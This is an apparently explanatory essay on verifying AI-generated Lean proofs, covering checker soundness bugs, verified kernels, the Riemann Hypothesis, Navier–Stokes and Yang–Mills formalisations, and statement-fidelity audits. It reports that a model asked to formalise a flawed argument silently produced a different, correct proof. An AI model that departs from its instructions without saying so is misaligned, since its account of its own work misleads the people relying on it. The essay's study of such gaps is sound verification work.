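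*Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic's critical commentary on the Collatz episode, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, an incorrect Lean "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's "proof" did not, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheat. The same post reports that Kumar used the bug in launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a rival checker he helped write. He therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the bug, although it was real.

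### Testing the checkers, and proving one correct

One response was to encourage more checkers and test them harder. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each checker on valid proofs and on invalid ones, many of which use known tricks. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. In late November it had 36 entries, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Nine entries accepted between one and six of the invalid proofs. The other 27, including nanoda and the official kernel, accepted none.

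A perfect score shows that a checker resists the tricks people have thought of so far. To rule out other tricks, somebody has to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Breitner first tried to have a checker justify each of its steps as it ran. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify the checker nanoda so that every Lean expression stood for a set. Whenever the program found that a term e had type t, it would also prove, in set theory, that the set for e was a member of the set for t. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so no term could be accepted as its proof. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and he eventually abandoned it.

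His later program, con-leche, has a single correctness proof that covers every run. Another checker, con-ron, also has a correctness proof. These proofs address both bugs in the code and doubts about Lean's logic. Comparing ordinary kernels can't settle those doubts, because they all implement the same logic. In the Arena, con-leche gave no wrong verdicts, but it declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. This limits which proofs it can check without making its verdicts less reliable.

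Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes both correctness proofs as "relative to set theory", meaning that they assume the axioms of set theory. If those axioms contradicted each other, the guarantee would be worthless. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. Logicians have shown that Lean's full logic is about as strong as the usual axioms of set theory plus axioms for certain very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. A correctness proof that covers all of Lean has to assume at least that much. Few mathematicians expect these axioms to contradict each other, and a contradiction would affect far more than Lean.

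The correctness proof is about the checker's source code, so anyone who runs the checker also relies on the compiler and the hardware. They must also trust that someone stated the correctness theorem properly, so Buzzard's question about the statement applies to the checker as well.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credited Claude with the crucial steps. He also wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense". That disclaimer has no bearing on whether the Lean code is valid,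 though it would be a good reason to stop reading a proof in ordinary language.

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The values of s where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all of these values have real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on.

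Mathlib already had a formal version of this statement. It requires that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of those negative even numbers, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, described the statement and the theory behind it more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he had no opportunity to adjust the definition to suit his proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which is about as good an answer to Buzzard's question about it as anyone could ask for.

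Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a running record of the other checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). On the day of the release, he reported that all 175,187 source files had compiled without errors. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions. The five main theorems include the hypothesis itself and a more general version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five depended only on the three standard axioms.

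To check that the code proved the right statement, community members wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. By that evening, comparator had matched the statements and checked the axioms, but its kernels were still running. A separate implementation of the same test in con-leche had confirmed all five theorems. The table shows the validity checks as of 22:05 UTC.

| Checker | What it read | Result |
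|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Each compiled file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Each compiled file separately | Accepted all, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The whole exported proof | Declined |
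| Lean's kernel | The whole exported proof | Still running |

The two entries that look like problems are harmless. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one of its types. The five files that hit lean4lean's step limit contained heavy `decide` computations and passed with a higher limit.

Alpöge's code was built with Lean 4.33.1, which has the string flaw that Trail of Bits found, so successful compilation alone would not have been enough. Acceptance by nanoda and con-leche is much stronger evidence, because both programs read only the exported terms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. Readers don't have to take his word for the results, because he also published the files, the logs and digital fingerprints of the data. Anyone with a computer with about 50 gigabytes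 of memory can build con-leche and repeat its check.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on 21 November and declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Their announcement also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, which relies on Sutherland's record as of 22 November, says that two checks with that kernel were still running. Perhaps somebody else's run had finished, or the communities were counting the file-by-file check. The conclusion that the proof is correct doesn't depend on resolving this discrepancy, since the official kernel had accepted every file and other checkers had accepted the whole export. The same article says that nanoda has been proved correct,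 but the communities claim this only for con-leche and con-ron.

The certification covers only the Riemann Hypothesis. The other four theorems passed the same mechanical checks, but anyone relying on them should also find out who has vetted their statements.

If the proof is invalid despite passing these checks, it must exploit flaws in several differently written programs at once, including one proved to have no such flaw. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports Sutherland's estimate that the probability of anything being wrong is "approximately zero". That seems right. Two checkers wrongly accepted Kumar's Collatz proof, but one was out of date, and con-leche didn't exist then.

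### Where the proof stands now

Mathematicians broadly accept the result. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but added that nobody understands it yet. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University calls the computer "way pickier than I am" and thinks that once he has worked through a proof it accepts, he will very probably be satisfied too.

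A shorter version may help. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and found it correct. Datta doesn't name the team, so this needs confirmation. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a rival proof, which Understanding AI describes as a 900-page draft that mathematicians were still working through in late November. If it holds up, it will independently confirm the hypothesis, but it won't show whether Alpöge's code is valid.

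The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for a solution. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it. Releasing Lean code on a personal website doesn't obviously meet the publication requirement. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2 December 2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

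## Checking that the formal text says what was meant

Language models can now translate whole papers into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. They can mistranslate either the statement of a theorem or the argument for it, and Lean's kernel can't detect either mistake. If the formal statement means the same as the original claim (statement fidelity), an accepted proof establishes the claim, however the model found it. But Lean's acceptance supports the written proof only if the formal proof follows the same reasoning.

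Saying that a paper "has been verified in Lean" blurs the difference between checking its theorem and checking its whole argument. Someone who wants to use the theorem only needs the formal statement to match the paper's. To borrow a lemma from page 95 or reuse the method, they also need the lemma and its argument to match, or have to check them by hand.

### Auditing a formal statement

A formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a person can read it even when the proof runs to millions of lines. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, de Moura (2026) predicts that AI will draft formal statements too, but says people will still have to confirm that "this is what I meant."

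The audit starts with the definitions. Every name in the statement stands for a definition, which may use other names, so the reader traces them until only standard ones are left. The reader can rely on Mathlib's definitions but has to read in full any that the author added. Comparator only checks that two versions agree, so it can't help with a new concept until somebody has written a definition of it that they trust.

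Next, the reader tries the statement on cases where the answer is known. The earlier faulty proof about squares relied on the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always smaller than (n + 2)². Lean nevertheless accepts this theorem, which seems to say that the difference is never negative:

```
theorem gap (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ (n + 2)^2 - (n^2 + n + 41) := Nat.zero_le _
```

The problem is that `n` is declared as a natural number (`n : ℕ`). In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so at n = 0 the difference is 0 instead of −37. The theorem is true only because no natural number is less than zero. If `ℕ` is replaced with the integers, `ℤ`, subtraction works as usual and the statement is false. Calculating the difference at n = 0 is enough to reveal the problem.

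If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is true but worthless. For example, no whole number n from 0 to 39 makes n² + n + 41 a square, so anything follows from assuming such an n, including 0 = 1. The best test is to find one example that satisfies all the hypotheses together. Asking a model to derive `False` from them can also help, although its failure proves little.

An extra hypothesis makes the theorem cover less than the paper claims. A missing one may mean the author proved something stronger, but it can also mean a default value is hiding a problem. Lean sets 0/0 to 0, so it accepts "x/x ≤ 1 for every real x". In ordinary mathematics, the claim makes sense only when x is not zero.

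Finally, a specialist who hasn't seen the original claim restates the formal statement in ordinary language, and somebody compares the restatement with the claim. The specialist shouldn't see the claim first because people who know what a statement is supposed to mean tend to read it that way. A model can write a restatement too, but it may correct the discrepancy the check is meant to find, for instance by adding "for nonzero x" to the claim about x/x.

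The comparison should include the announcement as well as the paper, because public claims don't always match the theorems behind them. For example, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that OpenAI's Yang–Mills code proves only a weak form of existence that the official prize problem excludes.

### What the zlib theorem covers

The same audit works on software. De Moura's talk opens with zlib, a library for compressing data that programmers wrote in the language C. A general-purpose AI converted it to Lean, passed the test suite and proved a theorem which, with the names shortened, reads:

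```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok data` means that decompression succeeded and returned the original data. The hypothesis `hsize` limits the theorem to inputs of fewer than 1024³ (1,073,741,824) bytes. The theorem doesn't cover an input of exactly that size, though such an input may well be recovered correctly too.

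Trying a known case shows that the theorem guarantees little else. It would still hold if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't imply that compressed data takes up less space. It also doesn't imply that other programs can read the output, that the program handles damaged files, or that it runs in a reasonable time. The test suite may provide evidence about some of these properties, but only from the cases it contains.

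The theorem is also about the Lean program, not the C library that computers already run, so an error in the C library would not contradict it. De Moura writes on one slide that the AI "proved the code correct", but in his conclusion he writes, more accurately, that it "proved the Lean version correct".

### A false proof that became a valid one

A faithful statement doesn't protect the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a cubic:

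p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1 is true, but GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof of it. According to that proof, p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative.

Both steps are wrong. The product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The conclusion would not follow even if the factorisation were right, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1.

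Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write the bad argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof, having silently worked out the right roots. A proof of that kind can be very short:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
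```

Lean correctly accepts the formal proof, and the theorem is now beyond reasonable doubt. But anyone who took this result as a check of the written proof would believe a false factorisation.

The formal proof can also use a different argument when the written one is valid. Another of their examples concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that is unchanged when its rows and columns are swapped. The claim is that the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. The written proof first changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become zero. The model's Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For a two-by-two matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two positions, the sum is a² + 2b² + c². Both proofs are valid, but Lean has checked only the second.

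These translations drift because of how models produce them. The model drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step compares the draft with the original reasoning. If the written proof depends on an error, the model can produce a draft that Lean accepts only by departing from the written proof.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof, found by an internal system, that it can. The system took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 on the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity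 learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the manuscript as a dense 166 pages. That makes the Lean code very important, and Quanta Magazine credits it with giving mathematicians confidence in the result.

OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the official problem, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A summary can easily omit this condition. In this proof the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without the force, so the construction doesn't show that an unforced fluid can break down.

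On 6 October Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison of the paper with the code. Their clearest finding concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about a smooth function F on a torus, which one can picture as a square with opposite edges joined, and about an operator N that takes the rate of change in one fixed direction. F has average zero, and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be:

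Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper's estimate requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The estimate in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Each additional derivative of F that one can bound shrinks the limit on wave k by a factor of about |k|, and undoing N can enlarge the wave by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave a limit of about 1/|k|³, and five leave 1/|k|⁴. The number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so adding up the waves gives sums that behave like

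1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … and 1/1³ + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …

Both are finite, so the paper can stop at four derivatives. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma based on the faster-shrinking series, so it needs a fifth.

This mismatch looks harmless. F has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more makes little difference, and the rest of the Lean proof works with five. The paper's short argument for four also appears sound, but readers have to judge it themselves because Lean has not checked it.

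The other mismatch they examine is more substantial. Part of the paper proves that two solutions must be identical. In doing so, it bounds a term involving pressure by a quantity B, which measures how much the two flows differ within a region. The bound in the Lean code also contains a quantity A, which measures how steeply that difference varies. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but it can't be used to remove A and recover the paper's bound from the Lean one. The arguments also differ, because the paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses only a special case that is easier to prove.

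According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. When the researchers named the passage that worried them, GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each mismatch. Their prompts invited it to agree, so its agreement alone would mean little, but it also gave page and line numbers that a person can look up. Asking a model where the code departs from the paper is therefore a good first step in comparing them. Those departures are also good places to start reading the written proof, since a model writing the code may have departed from the paper's argument because it could not make that argument work.

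Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They also concede that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the code accurately reflects a solution. In the same article, OpenAI responds that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova goes further, reporting that the company has confirmed the discrepancy.

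If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and the other is in an unrefereed manuscript. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description fits the main theorem but not the paper's Lemma 8.6, which the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalisation, which they summarise as saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this.

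Their example is an imaginary textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then there is no such least number, and the remark refers to an undefined r. A translator that must never mistranslate therefore has to determine whether such an n exists.

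The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n equals 0 whenever x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no n for which the equation has no solution, as the author intended. A Lean version can still compile, because Lean's `sInf`, which picks the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` makes n = 0 and r = 1 without warning, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. The earlier audit would catch this if the reader asked for a proof that n has its defining property. Zero lacks that property, because the equation has a solution when n = 0, namely x₁ = x₂ = 0.

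For other polynomials the question can be much harder. A machine that could look up the answer to any halting question could check each n in turn and stop at the first for which the equation has no solution. If every n has a solution, it would search for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, once the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no other method would let this machine answer the question in every case. They also show that, however powerful the machine's look-up table, adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n can produce a definition for which the machine cannot settle the question.

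This worst-case result shows that no translator can always answer and never make a mistake. It doesn't give an error rate for ordinary papers, which rarely define numbers by equations that nobody can solve. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no method works for all programs.

The theorem also depends on a demanding standard for translators. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", as Bastounis and colleagues recognise when they say that a careful system will have to leave many cases undecided. A translator can also avoid the problem by rendering the remark as "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook's author assumed that n exists and never made it a condition. But the translation makes that assumption explicit and leaves the hard part to whoever wants to prove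 that n exists.

None of this is needed to explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code. Comparing the two versions of Lemma 8.6 is enough to see that one has four where the other has five.

### How often models get the statement wrong

Measuring how often translations are wrong requires checking a sample of them. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 143 theorems from papers accepted at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Experts wrote a self-contained version of each theorem in ordinary language and, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a Lean version. The models then had eight attempts per theorem to turn the ordinary-language version into a Lean statement.

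Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 11.2% (16 of the 143). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.5%, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.1%. When the researchers supplied the formal statement and asked for a proof, Opus 5 succeeded on 28.7%. By these measures, stating a theorem formally was harder for the models than proving it.

The 89% of Opus 5's statements that failed the check include an unknown number of good ones. A statement passed only if an automatic search could prove that it and the experts' version implied each other. Two faithful translations can define the same concept in different ways, and the proof that they agree may be too long for the search to find.

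The test can also accept a wrong translation. Any two proved theorems imply each other, since one can ignore the assumption and repeat the proof of the conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are theorems, so a strong enough search would prove them equivalent. The risk is small for research theorems as long as the search can't prove them outright, but it will grow as automatic provers improve.

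Evidence from larger projects is rougher. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the code. Jack McCarthy notes that Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but he couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the parts of algebraic geometry the project had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib.

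These are forum comments about one or two books, so they don't give a rate for all 26, but they show how much a count can depend on who does the checking. Meta's project had tested its translations for fidelity, but mostly with other AI models.

The only published assessment of OpenAI's October manuscripts gives no numbers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the pairs of written and formal texts "diverge in subtle or significant ways". A Lean proof attached to one of those manuscripts should therefore raise a reader's trust in the formal theorem, but it should raise trust in the manuscript only as far as somebody has compared the two.

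### Whether to formalise everything at once

Avigad and colleagues wrote their post in response to calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. All seven have long experience with proof assistants and share the goal of formalising nearly every definition, theorem and proof. But they object to the haste, and consider a bad formalisation of known results worse than none.

The value of a formalisation depends largely on whether the theorem was in doubt. The Navier–Stokes result was in doubt, so the Lean code settled something people wanted to know. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalised it in 11 days. In such a case the value lies in what mathematicians can build on the code, and Avigad and colleagues expect that to be very little. They also describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formalisation of sphere-packing results that another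 team was working on. That team tried to clean up the generated code for the eight-dimensional case, found it more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

Code produced in 11 days may be easy to replace, but someone has to notice that it is poor. The sphere-packing team had experts who could see this, and the team replaced the code. A mistranslated statement in a library of millions of lines may go unnoticed, because it compiles just as a correct one does. Avigad and colleagues also fear that a large failure would discourage the careful work needed to recover from it.

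If a single statement in Mathlib were mistranslated, the theorems built on it would still follow from the definitions as written, but some of them would not mean what people took them to mean. Bastounis and colleagues go slightly too far when they warn that such an error could make everything built on it invalid.

Heavy use also tends to expose such errors, a check that a definition misses if nobody builds on it. Suppose a library defined "prime" to include 1. Sooner or later somebody would try to prove that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order, and would fail, because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

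## What a checked proof gives when nobody has understood it

Suppose a formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim and several independent checkers accept its proof, but no person has followed the argument. If the checkers are right, the proof is a demonstration. By Corcoran's standard, though, people who rely on the proof without following it have only very good testimony that a demonstration exists. Philosophers have argued about how much this matters since the 1970s, when a computer helped prove the four color theorem.

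### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

The four-colour theorem is the result that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. To prove it, we assume that some map needs a fifth colour and take such a map with the fewest countries. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it.

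In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken extended this idea to much more complicated arrangements of countries. They listed well over a thousand, showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to confirm that none of them could appear in one. The computer ran for over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) denied that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and confirm every step. For the part done by computer, mathematicians have two claims instead. The first is that if every arrangement on the list passes the test when a certain machine runs a certain program, none of them can occur in a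 smallest counterexample. The second is that they all did pass on such a machine, which is the report of an experiment. Belief in the theorem is therefore partly empirical. Tymoczko compared this to Martian mathematicians accepting whatever their brilliant colleague Simon says he has proved, even when they can't follow him. We have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but both groups rely on an authority.

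Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof and is no part of what makes it one. In his view, computers changed how proofs are checked but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the empirical element was not new, since anyone who adds up a long column of figures relies on having followed the rule correctly and written down the result they got. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make mathematical knowledge empirical, any more than relying on memory does when a reader on page 200 trusts a result proved on page 3.

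Long human proofs also depend on trust. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, takes up roughly ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has gone through all of it. Many mathematicians treated it as finished for some twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed a serious gap in 2004.

Teller seems right about what a proof is, and Tymoczko about why people believe the four-colour proof. But an experiment that others can repeat with different programs may deserve more confidence than a tired referee's reading. The four-colour proof was formalised in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, according to Asterisk's *automating math*, so belief in the theorem no longer depended on a program written for that one problem. The replies still leave one difference between the two kinds of proof, which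 is that a machine's proof can have parts nobody has ever understood, while each part of the classification had an author who understood it. The four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, according to the mathematician Terence Tao in Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*.

### From 99% to a formal proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, about 74%. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years, Xataka reports, they said they were "99% sure" it was correct. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* adds that they couldn't certify the proof as a whole.

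A 1% doubt about a single result is small, but such doubts compound when results depend on one another. If a theorem depends on ten others, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With a hundred, it is about 37%. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability". In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took until August 2014.

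Hales knew the strategy and could explain it, so the open question was whether the pages and calculations contained a mistake, which a kernel is good at deciding. The formal proof answered that question and left his understanding of the problem much as it was.

### The Yang–Mills proof

In the Yang–Mills case, a model supplied both the argument and the formal proof, and people had to work out afterwards what it had done. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) gives the official task, which is to prove that for every suitable choice of symmetry the quantum theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that every particle the theory predicts has a mass above some positive minimum. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part.

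OpenAI dates the model's written proof to 9 September and the end of the Lean formalisation to 16 October, in an announcement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI published its new mathematics results at once but left the release of the physics to an outside group, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The group's five members are the Nobel laureate David Gross, who leads it, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). They kept the 1,147-page text private because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times. The panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases called for immediate publication.

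On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. Mint reports that the physicists had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. If the kernel accepts a proof and competent people confirm that the statement is the right one, they can still accept the theorem without having followed any of the written proof.

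Their reason for continuing to withhold the text is less clear. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups had set AI agents to derive similar documents from it and publish them. The text is now public. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same hostile blog, reports that the committee relented about a month after the announcement, citing the controversy.

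The manuscript also covers a theory of quarks and what OpenAI calls a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. The blog calls that description fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. The blog also calls the committee's assessments of both parts highly incomplete. The acceptance of 10 November is not a reason to accept either part.

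Even for pure Yang–Mills theory, people disagree about what the accepted theorem amounts to. The official problem description, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, rules out proving existence by compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that some part of a sequence of approximations settles to a limit, but not what the limit is like. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …, for example, the odd-numbered terms settle at 1 and the even-numbered terms at −1, so proving that some part of the sequence has a limit doesn't determine which limit it is. One reader of the blog points out that, unless somebody rules it out, a construction of this general kind could turn out to be a theory in which particles don't interact at all.

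The blog claims that OpenAI's proof has this weakness. Two facts count against that claim: Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, sat on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten is quoted in Mint calling the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact shows that the Lean theorem meets the official wording. A specialist would have to work out which properties of the limit the theorem guarantees.

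Experts also had some idea beforehand of why the theory should exist. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that with ten Balabans it "would have been done by the 1990s". Jaffe and Frank Quinn wrote in 1993, in a passage that nLab quotes, that rigorous proof has the same role in mathematics as experiment has in natural science. The Lean code fits that comparison because it confirmed what theorists expected without explaining it.

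### Proof digestion

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the Fields medallist Tao asks what mathematicians should do with a long, verified proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the tool. He names the remaining work "proof digestion", which covers exposition, refereeing, publication and what he calls canonicalisation. Canonicalisation means giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", a phrase McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026).

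Euler's polynomial shows on a small scale what digestion adds. Lean's `ring` tactic confirmed that f(40 + k²) = f(k − 1) × f(k), but the check gives no hint of why the inputs should be 40 plus a square. To find out, take any polynomial of the form f(n) = n² + bn + c and add a number t to n:

f(n + t) = f(n) + t(2n + b) + t².

If t is f(n) itself, every term on the right is a multiple of f(n), and taking out that factor leaves

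f(n + f(n)) = f(n) × (1 + 2n + b + f(n)) = f(n) × f(n + 1).

In Euler's case, putting n = k − 1 makes n + f(n) equal to 40 + k², which is where the squares come from. The number 41 has no special role. If f(n) = n² + 1, for instance, then f(2) × f(3) = 5 × 10 = 50 = f(7). The original identity was already certain, but the second argument adds a reason for it, a trick to try elsewhere and a theorem about every polynomial of that form.

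A proof can be surveyable in Tymoczko's sense and still not explain why the result holds. In 2026 a counterexample appeared to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Tao's remark that a brief calculation verifies the example, although a general map of its degree, seven, has only 360 degrees of freedom to satisfy 1,329 equations. Those numbers fit a map in three variables. Each of its three polynomials has 120 coefficients, and its determinant can have degree 18 and so 1,330 coefficients, all of which must vanish except the constant. Tao rebuilt the example from products of low-degree polynomials, which removed most of the apparent miracles, but one still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

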